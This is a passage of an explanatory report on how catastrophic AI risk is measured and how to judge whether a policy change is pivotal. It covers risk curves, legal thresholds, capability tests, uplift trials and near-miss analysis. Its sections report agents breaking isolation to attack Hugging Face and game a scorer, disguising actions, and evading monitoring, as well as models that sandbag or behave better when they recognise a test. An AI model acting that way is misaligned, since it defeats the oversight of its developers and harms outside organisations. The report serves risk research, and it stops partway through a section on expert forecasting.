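# Measuring catastrophic AI risk and judging whether a policy change is pivotal

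## What is measured, and what would make a policy change pivotal

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance and size of very large harm from artificial intelligence within a stated period, using a stated measure such as deaths or dollars. Nobody has yet observed such a catastrophe, but frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) publish policies for preventing one, and legislatures have begun to pass laws about it. Judging whether a new policy or law matters requires estimating both the risk and how much the policy or law changes it. A policy change is pivotal if it changes the risk by a stated, large amount compared with what would have happened without it.

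### Risk as a list of scenarios

The usual definition of risk comes out of nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split a risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? An answer to all three is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the full set of triplets:

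R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They distinguished risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in a liner. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to AI. A model's capabilities are a source of risk but not yet a risk, so a test score is one input to a risk estimate.

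Kaplan and Garrick also objected to the formula "risk is probability times consequence". A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-100,000 chance of 10 million deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, but few people would treat them alike. They proposed instead a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. An invented ten-year forecast might give a 5% chance of an AI disaster that kills 100 people, a 1% chance of one that kills 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 2 million, with at most one of them happening. The chance of more than 50 deaths is then 6.1%, and the chance of more than a million is 0.1%. Two analysts who agree on the whole forecast could each report a different one of these numbers as "the catastrophic risk" because they set different thresholds for a catastrophe.

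Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment from 1975, complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category for everything nobody has thought of and giving it its own probability. Nothing in that category has happened so far, which is decent evidence of a low probability for a machine that has run unchanged for decades, but much weaker evidence for AI models. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that general-purpose systems keep gaining abilities and can fail in ways that are hard to list in advance.

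### Where "catastrophic" begins

California set a low bar in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done something on a short list:

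- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the number as more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50.

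*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, sets a far higher threshold for catastrophe than California law does. It defines a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to things such as democratic norms. An AI accident that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California law but "substantial" on the survey's five-step scale, two steps below catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of reaching the survey's catastrophic level within five years.

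Human extinction is the most severe outcome, and researchers have no past cases of it to study, since no one would be left to record one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, reserve the term "strict loss of control" for events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as extinction. Under this definition, a disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would not count. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, use "existential risk" more broadly, to include the collapse of civilisation.

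In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) asked how the developer Anthropic justified the thresholds in its 2023 policy, "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Thresholds of this kind equate money with human harm at very different rates. SB 53 equates $1 billion with 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $20 million a person. The expert survey equates $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. A question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, implies $2 billion per death. Presumably nobody means these figures as prices for a life, but they determine which disasters qualify. In the expert survey, a very expensive event with no deaths qualifies easily, and Saeri and colleagues concede that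 respondents may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Some of the probability that the survey attaches to "catastrophe" may therefore be the probability of large financial losses with few or no deaths.

The wording about causes matters as much as the numbers. Anthropic's 2023 definition covered only devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh objects that this leaves out an arms race set off by AI, or several models that are harmless alone but dangerous together. SB 53 requires only a material contribution, but its single-incident rule still excludes harm that builds up slowly.

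### Observed, tested and argued links

The claim that catastrophic AI risk is largely conceptual concerns the chain of events that leads to the harm. People have seen some links in real incidents, have produced others only in tests, and believe in the rest because of an argument. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That link counts as observed because the victim was a real company. California's SB 53 makes a similar distinction. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception.

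The table gives grades for one path through loss of control and one through misuse. In the misuse path, "uplift" means how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had.

| Path | Link | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A model escapes its confinement and attacks an outside organisation | Observed |
| Loss of control | It copies itself elsewhere and keeps running against its developer's wishes | Tested, in evaluations of autonomous replication |
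| Loss of control | It gains so much access and so many resources that nobody can shut it down | Argued |
| Loss of control | It causes deaths on a scale from which humanity does not recover | Argued |
| Misuse | Someone sets out to use disease as a weapon | Observed, long before AI |
| Misuse | An AI model gives that person real uplift | Tested, in trials and expert probing |
| Misuse | With that help the person makes and releases a working agent | Argued |
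| Misuse | The outbreak kills more than a million people | Argued, by analogy with natural pandemics |

The grades describe the kind of evidence for each link, not its likelihood, so an argued link can be more probable than an observed one. In both paths, the evidence stops before the harm becomes catastrophic. The Hugging Face breach looks like what Stix and colleagues call a "deviation", a somewhat harmful event that is relatively easy to contain. Between a deviation and extinction they place "bounded" loss of control, which is very damaging and hard to contain, but not impossible. They argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, because AI systems will acquire more access and permissions and some malfunction will eventually follow. They present this as a theoretical argument and give no probability for it. A sceptic can accept the breach and every test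 result and still reject the step to a system nobody can shut down. More incidents like the breach would do only a little to settle that disagreement.

Uncertainty about a link can come from chance or from ignorance. Suppose a filter blocks dangerous requests to a model, and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts to get past it. If the filter misses 1% of attempts, the attacker has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Whether this attacker succeeds is then a matter of luck, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the miss rate is 0.1% or 10%. The attacker's chance of success is then either about 10% or nearly 100%, and an analyst who finds both rates equally plausible would report 55%, which is wrong in either case. More testing of the filter would reduce the epistemic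 uncertainty but not the aleatoric uncertainty.

Touzet and colleagues argue that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, because there is little history to go on, outside researchers often cannot inspect the models, and training produces systems whose inner workings even their developers cannot fully explain. This kind of uncertainty can be very large. Beard and colleagues describe two published estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza that differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, even though both came from the same simple model.

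### What makes a policy change pivotal

Many of the policies at issue are frontier safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will test their models for catastrophic risks and respond to what the tests find. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote early ones in 2023 and 2024, and companies have published more since 16 developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The frameworks centre on if-then commitments, which say that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will apply certain safeguards or hold the model back. For example, under the first version of Anthropic's policy, a low-level ability to replicate autonomously was enough to move a model to a higher safety level with stricter rules. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and any material change to it.

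Whether a change to a framework or a law is pivotal depends on the size of its effect, how long the effect lasts, and what would have happened without the change (the counterfactual). In another invented example, the chance of an AI disaster that kills more than a million people is 1% a year, and a new rule halves it. Over ten years the chance falls from 9.6% to 4.9%, a cut of 4.7 percentage points. If the legislature would have passed the same rule a year later anyway, the ten-year chance without the change would have been 5.4% (one year at 1% and nine at 0.5%), so the change lowers it by only about half a point. The reduction is also about half a point if nobody else would have passed the rule but a new government repeals it after a year.

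Analysts should choose how large a change in risk must be to count as pivotal before they look at the case. With a threshold of one percentage point over ten years, the rule above is pivotal only if it stays in force and nobody else would have passed it soon anyway. A change that increases risk can also be pivotal, for example when a developer drops a safeguard and its rivals then do the same.

Analysts can easily get the counterfactual wrong by using a convenient baseline. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the expert survey, describes "business as usual" as a world in which organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. This is a reasonable scenario for an expert survey but a poor counterfactual for a single policy, because other companies and governments go on acting whether or not the policy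 exists. Beard and colleagues suspect that business-as-usual baselines generally overstate future risk for roughly this reason, though they allow that growing economies can also become more fragile. An analyst who uses such a baseline will tend to credit one policy with reductions that others would have achieved without it.

News coverage is a bad guide to whether a policy change is pivotal. In 2026, as Semafor reported, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and President Trump floated further controls on AI development, but neither affects the risk until somebody acts on it. A change can also be irreversible without being pivotal. Nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) once a developer has published them, but the release hardly changes the risk if equally capable weights are already public. A temporary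 rule could be pivotal if it covered the most dangerous years. A symbolic change leaves conduct as it was, as when a developer writes into its framework something it already does. If the written promise later stops the developer from abandoning the practice, that effect counts, but whoever claims it has to show it. This use of "pivotal" differs from the phrase "pivotal act" in writing on AI alignment, which means a single drastic action, usually taken with the help of a powerful AI system, that would stop anyone from building a dangerous one.

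### Comparing policies without an absolute number

Judging a policy change requires some measure of risk, but comparing two policies may not require an absolute estimate. Suppose a misuse catastrophe requires that someone tries (probability p₁), that a model then gives real help (p₂), and that the attack then succeeds (p₃). The overall probability is p₁p₂p₃. If p₂ is 0.2 under policy A and 0.1 under policy B, and the policies don't affect p₁ or p₃, those two terms cancel in the ratio and the risk under B is half the risk under A. An analyst can therefore rank the policies while knowing almost nothing about p₁ and p₃. But the ratio is wrong if attackers whom one model refuses turn to another with weaker safeguards.

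Kaplan and Garrick thought that people never avoid risk and only choose between risks, but they were wary of analysts who resorted to "relative risk" because they did not trust their own absolute figures. They preferred to show the uncertainty in the curves and compare the curves for both options. The curves can cross, which a single ratio would not reveal. A policy that prevents many small incidents but makes a rare, huge one slightly more likely will look better at SB 53's threshold of 50 people and worse at a million deaths.

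A ratio also can't show that a change is pivotal, because the size of the reduction depends on the starting risk. Halving a risk of 10% removes five percentage points, while halving a risk of 0.001% removes 0.0005 percentage points. Anyone who calls a change pivotal therefore needs at least a rough absolute figure, and most of the uncertainty in that figure comes from links that nobody has observed.

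## Gathering evidence from tests, trials and incidents

Most of the evidence about links that nobody has observed comes from tests of AI models, and a test result is several steps away from actual harm. A model that scores 90% on an exam about handling viruses has shown some capability. For anyone to die as a result, the model must also tend to use that capability, someone with bad intentions must have access to the model, the safeguards must fail, that person must attempt to cause harm, and the attempt must do damage. When the danger is loss of control, the model itself makes the attempt. Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps.

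| Step | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Exams, software tasks, simulated networks | Whether the skill carries over to messier real work |
| Tendency | Staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, records of real use | Whether the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Access | Trials in which people use the model, records of who can use it and with what permissions | People who steal a model or download an open one |
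| Safeguards | Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker | Attackers with more time or better ideas |
| Attempt | Crime and intelligence records, incidents | People whom nobody has caught |
| Damage | Past disasters, simulations | Harms larger than any on record |

A better exam score changes only the first row. If the attacker's main difficulty is practical laboratory work, the risk may barely change. A low score can be more useful, because a model that cannot do the task at all breaks the chain at the start. But this holds only if the testers elicited the model's best performance, since a capable model will score low if it is given too little time or poor tools.

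### What a score measures

Social scientists often have to measure something they cannot see, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They use a measurement model, which connects the hidden quantity (the construct) to data they can collect, such as criminal history. Kasirzadeh interprets frontier safety frameworks as measurement models. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, the construct is catastrophic risk. The data are an AI model's capabilities, its results on particular tasks, such as those about biological weapons, the setting in which Anthropic uses it, and red-teaming results. Anthropic used these data to assign an AI Safety Level, which determined the precautions.

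As a measurement tool, a framework has to meet the usual standards of reliability and construct validity. It is reliable if different evaluators would put the same model at the same level, and valid if the level reflects catastrophic risk. A test can easily be reliable without being valid. A computer-marked multiple-choice exam in virology gives nearly the same score every time, yet it may mostly measure memory for textbooks rather than whether the model can guide a beginner through an experiment. Kasirzadeh also points out that the safety levels are only a ranking. Level 3 is above level 2, but the difference isn't defined in deaths or probability, so an analyst cannot use a change of level to calculate how much a policy changed the risk.

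Kasirzadeh is most critical of red-teaming, because the results depend on the testers' skill and imagination, no team can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, and the public will use a model differently from the testers. A developer that works from a narrow list of threats, or that assesses each model on its own, can therefore place a dangerous model at too low a level. She would add formal verification and monitoring of real use, and would set the higher levels more cautiously until better tests exist. She identifies ways these assessments could be invalid, but doesn't show that any model was placed at the wrong level or estimate how often that happens.

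Both problems are easy to see in a measure published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a suite of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. It fits a curve to each model's success rate against the time the tasks took people, then uses the curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives this length as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

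The last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the suite. By May 2026, METR was describing measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The suite could show that a model had passed 16 hours but not by how much, so a developer with a higher capability threshold could not have used it to check whether a model had crossed that threshold.

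In November, METR raised the upper limit of what its tests can measure with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, for instance, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

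Even with longer tasks, the suite may not measure the right thing. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's original tasks involve no other agents, that a computer can mark every answer, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart's trend implied.

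These are good reasons not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of who will lose their job, but they apply less neatly to catastrophic risk. Success at breaking into a computer can be checked automatically, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, so tidy software tasks may represent hacking better than they represent office work. They probably represent laboratory biology worse than they represent hacking or office work. A test can be more valid for one link than for another, so an analyst has to ask how well it measures the link in question.

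### Adding people, and adding steps

An uplift trial checks a model's biology score against what people can do with the model. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet, and gave them a sequence of laboratory procedures. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core sequence, the main endpoint, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, or about four people compared with five. The researchers also pooled the individual procedures and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's success by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from making novices about a quarter less successful to making them more than two and a half times as successful.

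Hardly anyone finished in either group, so the trial could reliably detect only a large effect on its main endpoint. By the standard formula, a trial with about 76 people per group and a 6.6% success rate without AI has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises completion to about 22%, more than three times as high. The trial is decent evidence against an enormous effect on beginners, but it cannot rule out a doubling. A doubling could matter a great deal in a scenario where the number of capable attackers limits the harm.

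The result concerns models that developers had already replaced when the trial appeared, and people with little training working for a limited time. A graduate student who has the lab skills but lacks one piece of advice might gain more, or might gain nothing because a colleague could have supplied it. The interval is too wide to support the claim that "AI gives no uplift". Even with older models, the trial is useful as one of the few checks on whether exam scores carry over to laboratory work, and for novices in 2025 they carried over poorly.

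Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, so testers can run models without human participants. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called ranges, where a model must complete a whole attack, from first entry to control of the network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer version finished the first range more often and also completed a second, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

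A range has better construct validity than a list of separate puzzles, because the model has to keep track of its progress through a long attack and recover from its own mistakes. But these ranges had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that a model can take over a weakly defended network, but not whether it could take over a well-defended one. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since three successes are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

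### Models that recognise a test

Every test of tendency relies on the model behaving as it would outside the test. That assumption is harder to defend now that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which the model recognised a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

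Models may behave well in tests and badly afterwards. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) is consistent with this concern. Peralice gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the main result comes from a single environment.

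A larger comparison found the reverse. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models' written reasoning included a remark that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

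The model's guess about the test's purpose mattered more than whether it noticed the test. When a model worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers caution that the test and real cases are only roughly matched and that six models are few. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that every test makes the model look safer than it is and simply add a margin to the risk, because the error can go either way.

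The published rates of test awareness are probably too low as well, since researchers mostly count cases where a model writes down its suspicion. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, thought its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic also raised the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Sandbagging would undermine the most useful inference in the chain, which is that a route is closed because the model cannot carry it out.

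Developers have responded by making tests more realistic, for example by building them from real internal transcripts. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that this helps only for a while, because inconsistencies in a simulated tool's replies can reveal the test, and each generation of models detects more of them. Records of real use avoid this problem, but they are available only after the model is in use and contain few of the extreme situations that matter most for catastrophic risk.

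### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that the tests are perfect, the model suspects nothing, and it never once does the forbidden thing. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record doesn't rule out at the 95% level, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

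The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. A thousand clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, testers need about three million clean runs. Even one failure in a million could be too many for a product used ten million times a day, because it would mean ten failures a day, although most might be harmless.

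The rule assumes independent trials, which testers often don't have. If the thousand runs consist of 20 prompts repeated 50 times each, and the outcome depends only on the prompt, then the testers have only 20 independent trials and the upper bound is about 14%. Evaluation awareness also shrinks the effective sample. If a model detects the test in 80% of runs and always behaves safely when it does, only the other 200 runs are informative about how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.5%.

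Real use breaks the assumption more thoroughly. Attackers search for inputs that work instead of picking them at random, and one who succeeds can pass the method to everyone else. Millions of copies of a model also share the same weights, so a flaw in one copy is a flaw in all of them. The same average failure rate of one in a million could mean scattered single failures, or no failures for months and then thousands in an afternoon, and the chance of a catastrophe is very different in each case.

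The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* tries to estimate the risk of a catastrophic failure without having to observe one. Let M(x) be what a model does with an input x, D the distribution of inputs it may receive, and C a detector that outputs 1 when an action would be catastrophic. The risk is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. If this probability is tiny, even billions of samples may contain no catastrophic action.

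The researchers propose estimating the probability from the model's internal structure. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each producing numbers called activations. The researchers start with a description of the likely inputs, compute roughly how the first layer's activations would be distributed, use that to do the same for the second layer, and continue to the last. The final distribution assigns some probability to catastrophe even though nobody has found an input that causes one. In the simplest version, they summarise each layer by the averages of its activations and how they vary together. In another, they describe each layer's activations as a sum of features that switch on independently.

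In their example, the detector reacts only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active one time in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability that it reacts is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But if one underlying cause, such as the model deciding to do harm, switched on all 20 together, the probability could be close to one in a hundred.

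The Center replies that in that case the estimate can still be useful without being accurate. A well-meaning model would almost never commit a complicated catastrophic act by accident, while a model hiding bad intentions would commit one far more often, so even a crude method might distinguish the two. The idea is still being researched, and in experiments it did not outperform importance sampling, an established technique in which testers deliberately draw suspicious inputs more often and then correct the estimate to account for this. The Center also doesn't yet know how to build the detector C. For now, test results alone can't support a claim that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, so anyone who makes that claim is also relying on an argument about the model or its safeguards.

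### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators also have few disasters to learn from, so they study accidents that almost happened. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the fault before it did any damage. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same type stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there had never heard about the earlier event, and part of the core melted.

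Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme of accident precursor analysis. For each event, its analysts estimate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong. If a failure left two barriers standing, and those barriers would fail one time in 50 and one time in 20, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/1,000. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Adding up the conditional probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years of operation gives a rough accident rate, even if no accident has occurred. For example, three precursors with probabilities of 0.01, 0.002 and 0.001 in 1,000 reactor-years give a rate of 0.013/1,000, or about one accident in 77,000 reactor-years.

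AI has the beginnings of an incident record. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR grades each case by how far the agent overstepped and how far it deceived, and links the grades to how much oversight would have caught the behavior. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped and deceived to some degree, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence.

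Nobody can yet calculate a rate from this list, because no outsider knows how many times AI agents ran without trouble, and companies mostly choose what to publish. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, knows how many reactors ran and for how long, and operators have to report events. Of the 24 cases that METR drew from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic's models may misbehave more, but it is more likely that Anthropic published more.

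### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious precursor so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran many agents in parallel, with weaker safeguards than in its public products, and intended to isolate them from each other and from the internet. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

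The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set, and they believed that an automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and, separately, administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion.

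Precursor analysis identifies which barriers failed and which remained. METR had provided a baseline in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust against efforts to shut it down. The table shows how the July events change the grades for the links on a loss-of-control path.

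| Link | Before July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get out of confinement and attack an outside organisation, with no human directing them | Argued, from tests of the separate skills | Observed |
| Hundreds of agents that should be isolated work together on a forbidden project | Argued | Observed |
| Agents falsify the record of their own actions | Argued | Observed, in small trials |
| The developer fails to notice for days | Argued | Observed, where its monitors of the models' reasoning were not running |
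| Agents copy themselves elsewhere and keep running against the developer's wishes | Tested | Tested |
| Agents withstand a determined effort to shut them down | Argued | Argued |
| Agents cause mass deaths | Argued | Argued |

In the incident in the third row, about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained actions that an agent had disguised as something else. The disguises were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents that explained themselves were trying to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators found no agent that had managed to rewrite its record afterwards, but they could not rule it out. The same techniques would work on a log that a human reads, so the incident is evidence that agents can conceal their actions from humans, but not that they have a motive to.

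The lower rows stayed the same because the agents were not trying to survive or to gain power for its own sake. OpenAI stopped the runs when it discovered the activity, and its account describes no agent that copied a model's weights to an outside computer. Some agents refused to take part. A sceptic can fairly describe the episode as a badly isolated test full of unsolvable tasks, in which the models pursued a passing grade with extreme persistence, but that description is compatible with the upper rows of the table. The episode still showed agents attacking a real company without instructions and cooperating in large numbers against the rules, which some people had doubted would happen.

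How close the incident came to something worse depends on the barriers that OpenAI had not switched on. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. It also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A precursor analysis would use these figures as the failure rates of the remaining barriers, and they are reassuring. But OpenAI produced them itself after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A monitor that would have caught this incident may do worse on the next one, particularly if the agents try to deceive it.

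The human barriers failed much as they had between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the May sighting was, and the hacking tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has since tightened its rules for escalating concerns and paused some training. For a risk estimate, noticing a warning sign and acting on it are separate steps, and here the company failed to act even on some signs that its staff had noticed.

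One of the investigators, Cotra (2026), draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In her personal view, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to set up a covert and lasting deployment inside an AI company, and she thinks it plausible that they could then corrupt the company's monitoring and future models. Her "halfway" describes how far the agents' behaviour has moved in the scale of their cooperation, their ambition and their deceptiveness, not a 50% probability of takeover. Takeover could still be unlikely if the remaining steps are the hard ones. Her forecast about covert deployments is more useful to an analyst because it is specific enough to test.

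The evidence about the incident also has weaknesses. OpenAI set the period under investigation and agreed seven questions with the outside investigators. Six were close to ones METR had proposed earlier, and one was added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could also redact anything in the investigators' report that was not already public. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the agents making errors and could not rule out that the agents had misled them. The investigation also did not cover whether the agents involved in the attack would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is what a precursor analyst most needs to know. METR has since called for independent investigations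 of root causes. Outsiders could then run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Analysts could use repeated runs to estimate conditional probabilities, which they cannot do from a single incident.

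## Asking experts, and stating how much is ignorance

Analysts mostly have to rely on people's judgement for links that no test or incident has covered, such as the step from a rogue deployment to mass deaths. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting that judgement. The organisers write a precise question with a deadline, recruit a panel, usually let its members see one another's reasons and revise their answers, and then combine the answers into one figure. They can ask about a single link, such as the chance that an attack succeeds once a model has helped the attacker, but the best-known exercises ask about the whole catastrophe at once.

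### Three exercises

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. In a summary written with the Institute, Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasoning. The organisers gave prizes for good reasoning.

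Forecasters cannot be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored better the closer they came. The organisers hoped that careful people who work hard on a question would move towards the truth, so that trying to predict their answers would mean trying to predict the truth. But the method also rewards knowing the other participants. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members talk to each other a lot. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, well below the 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. It is hard to tell whether they had better judgement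 or just knew their colleagues better.

Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm what they already thought than if they were patiently weighing evidence. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future, where they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

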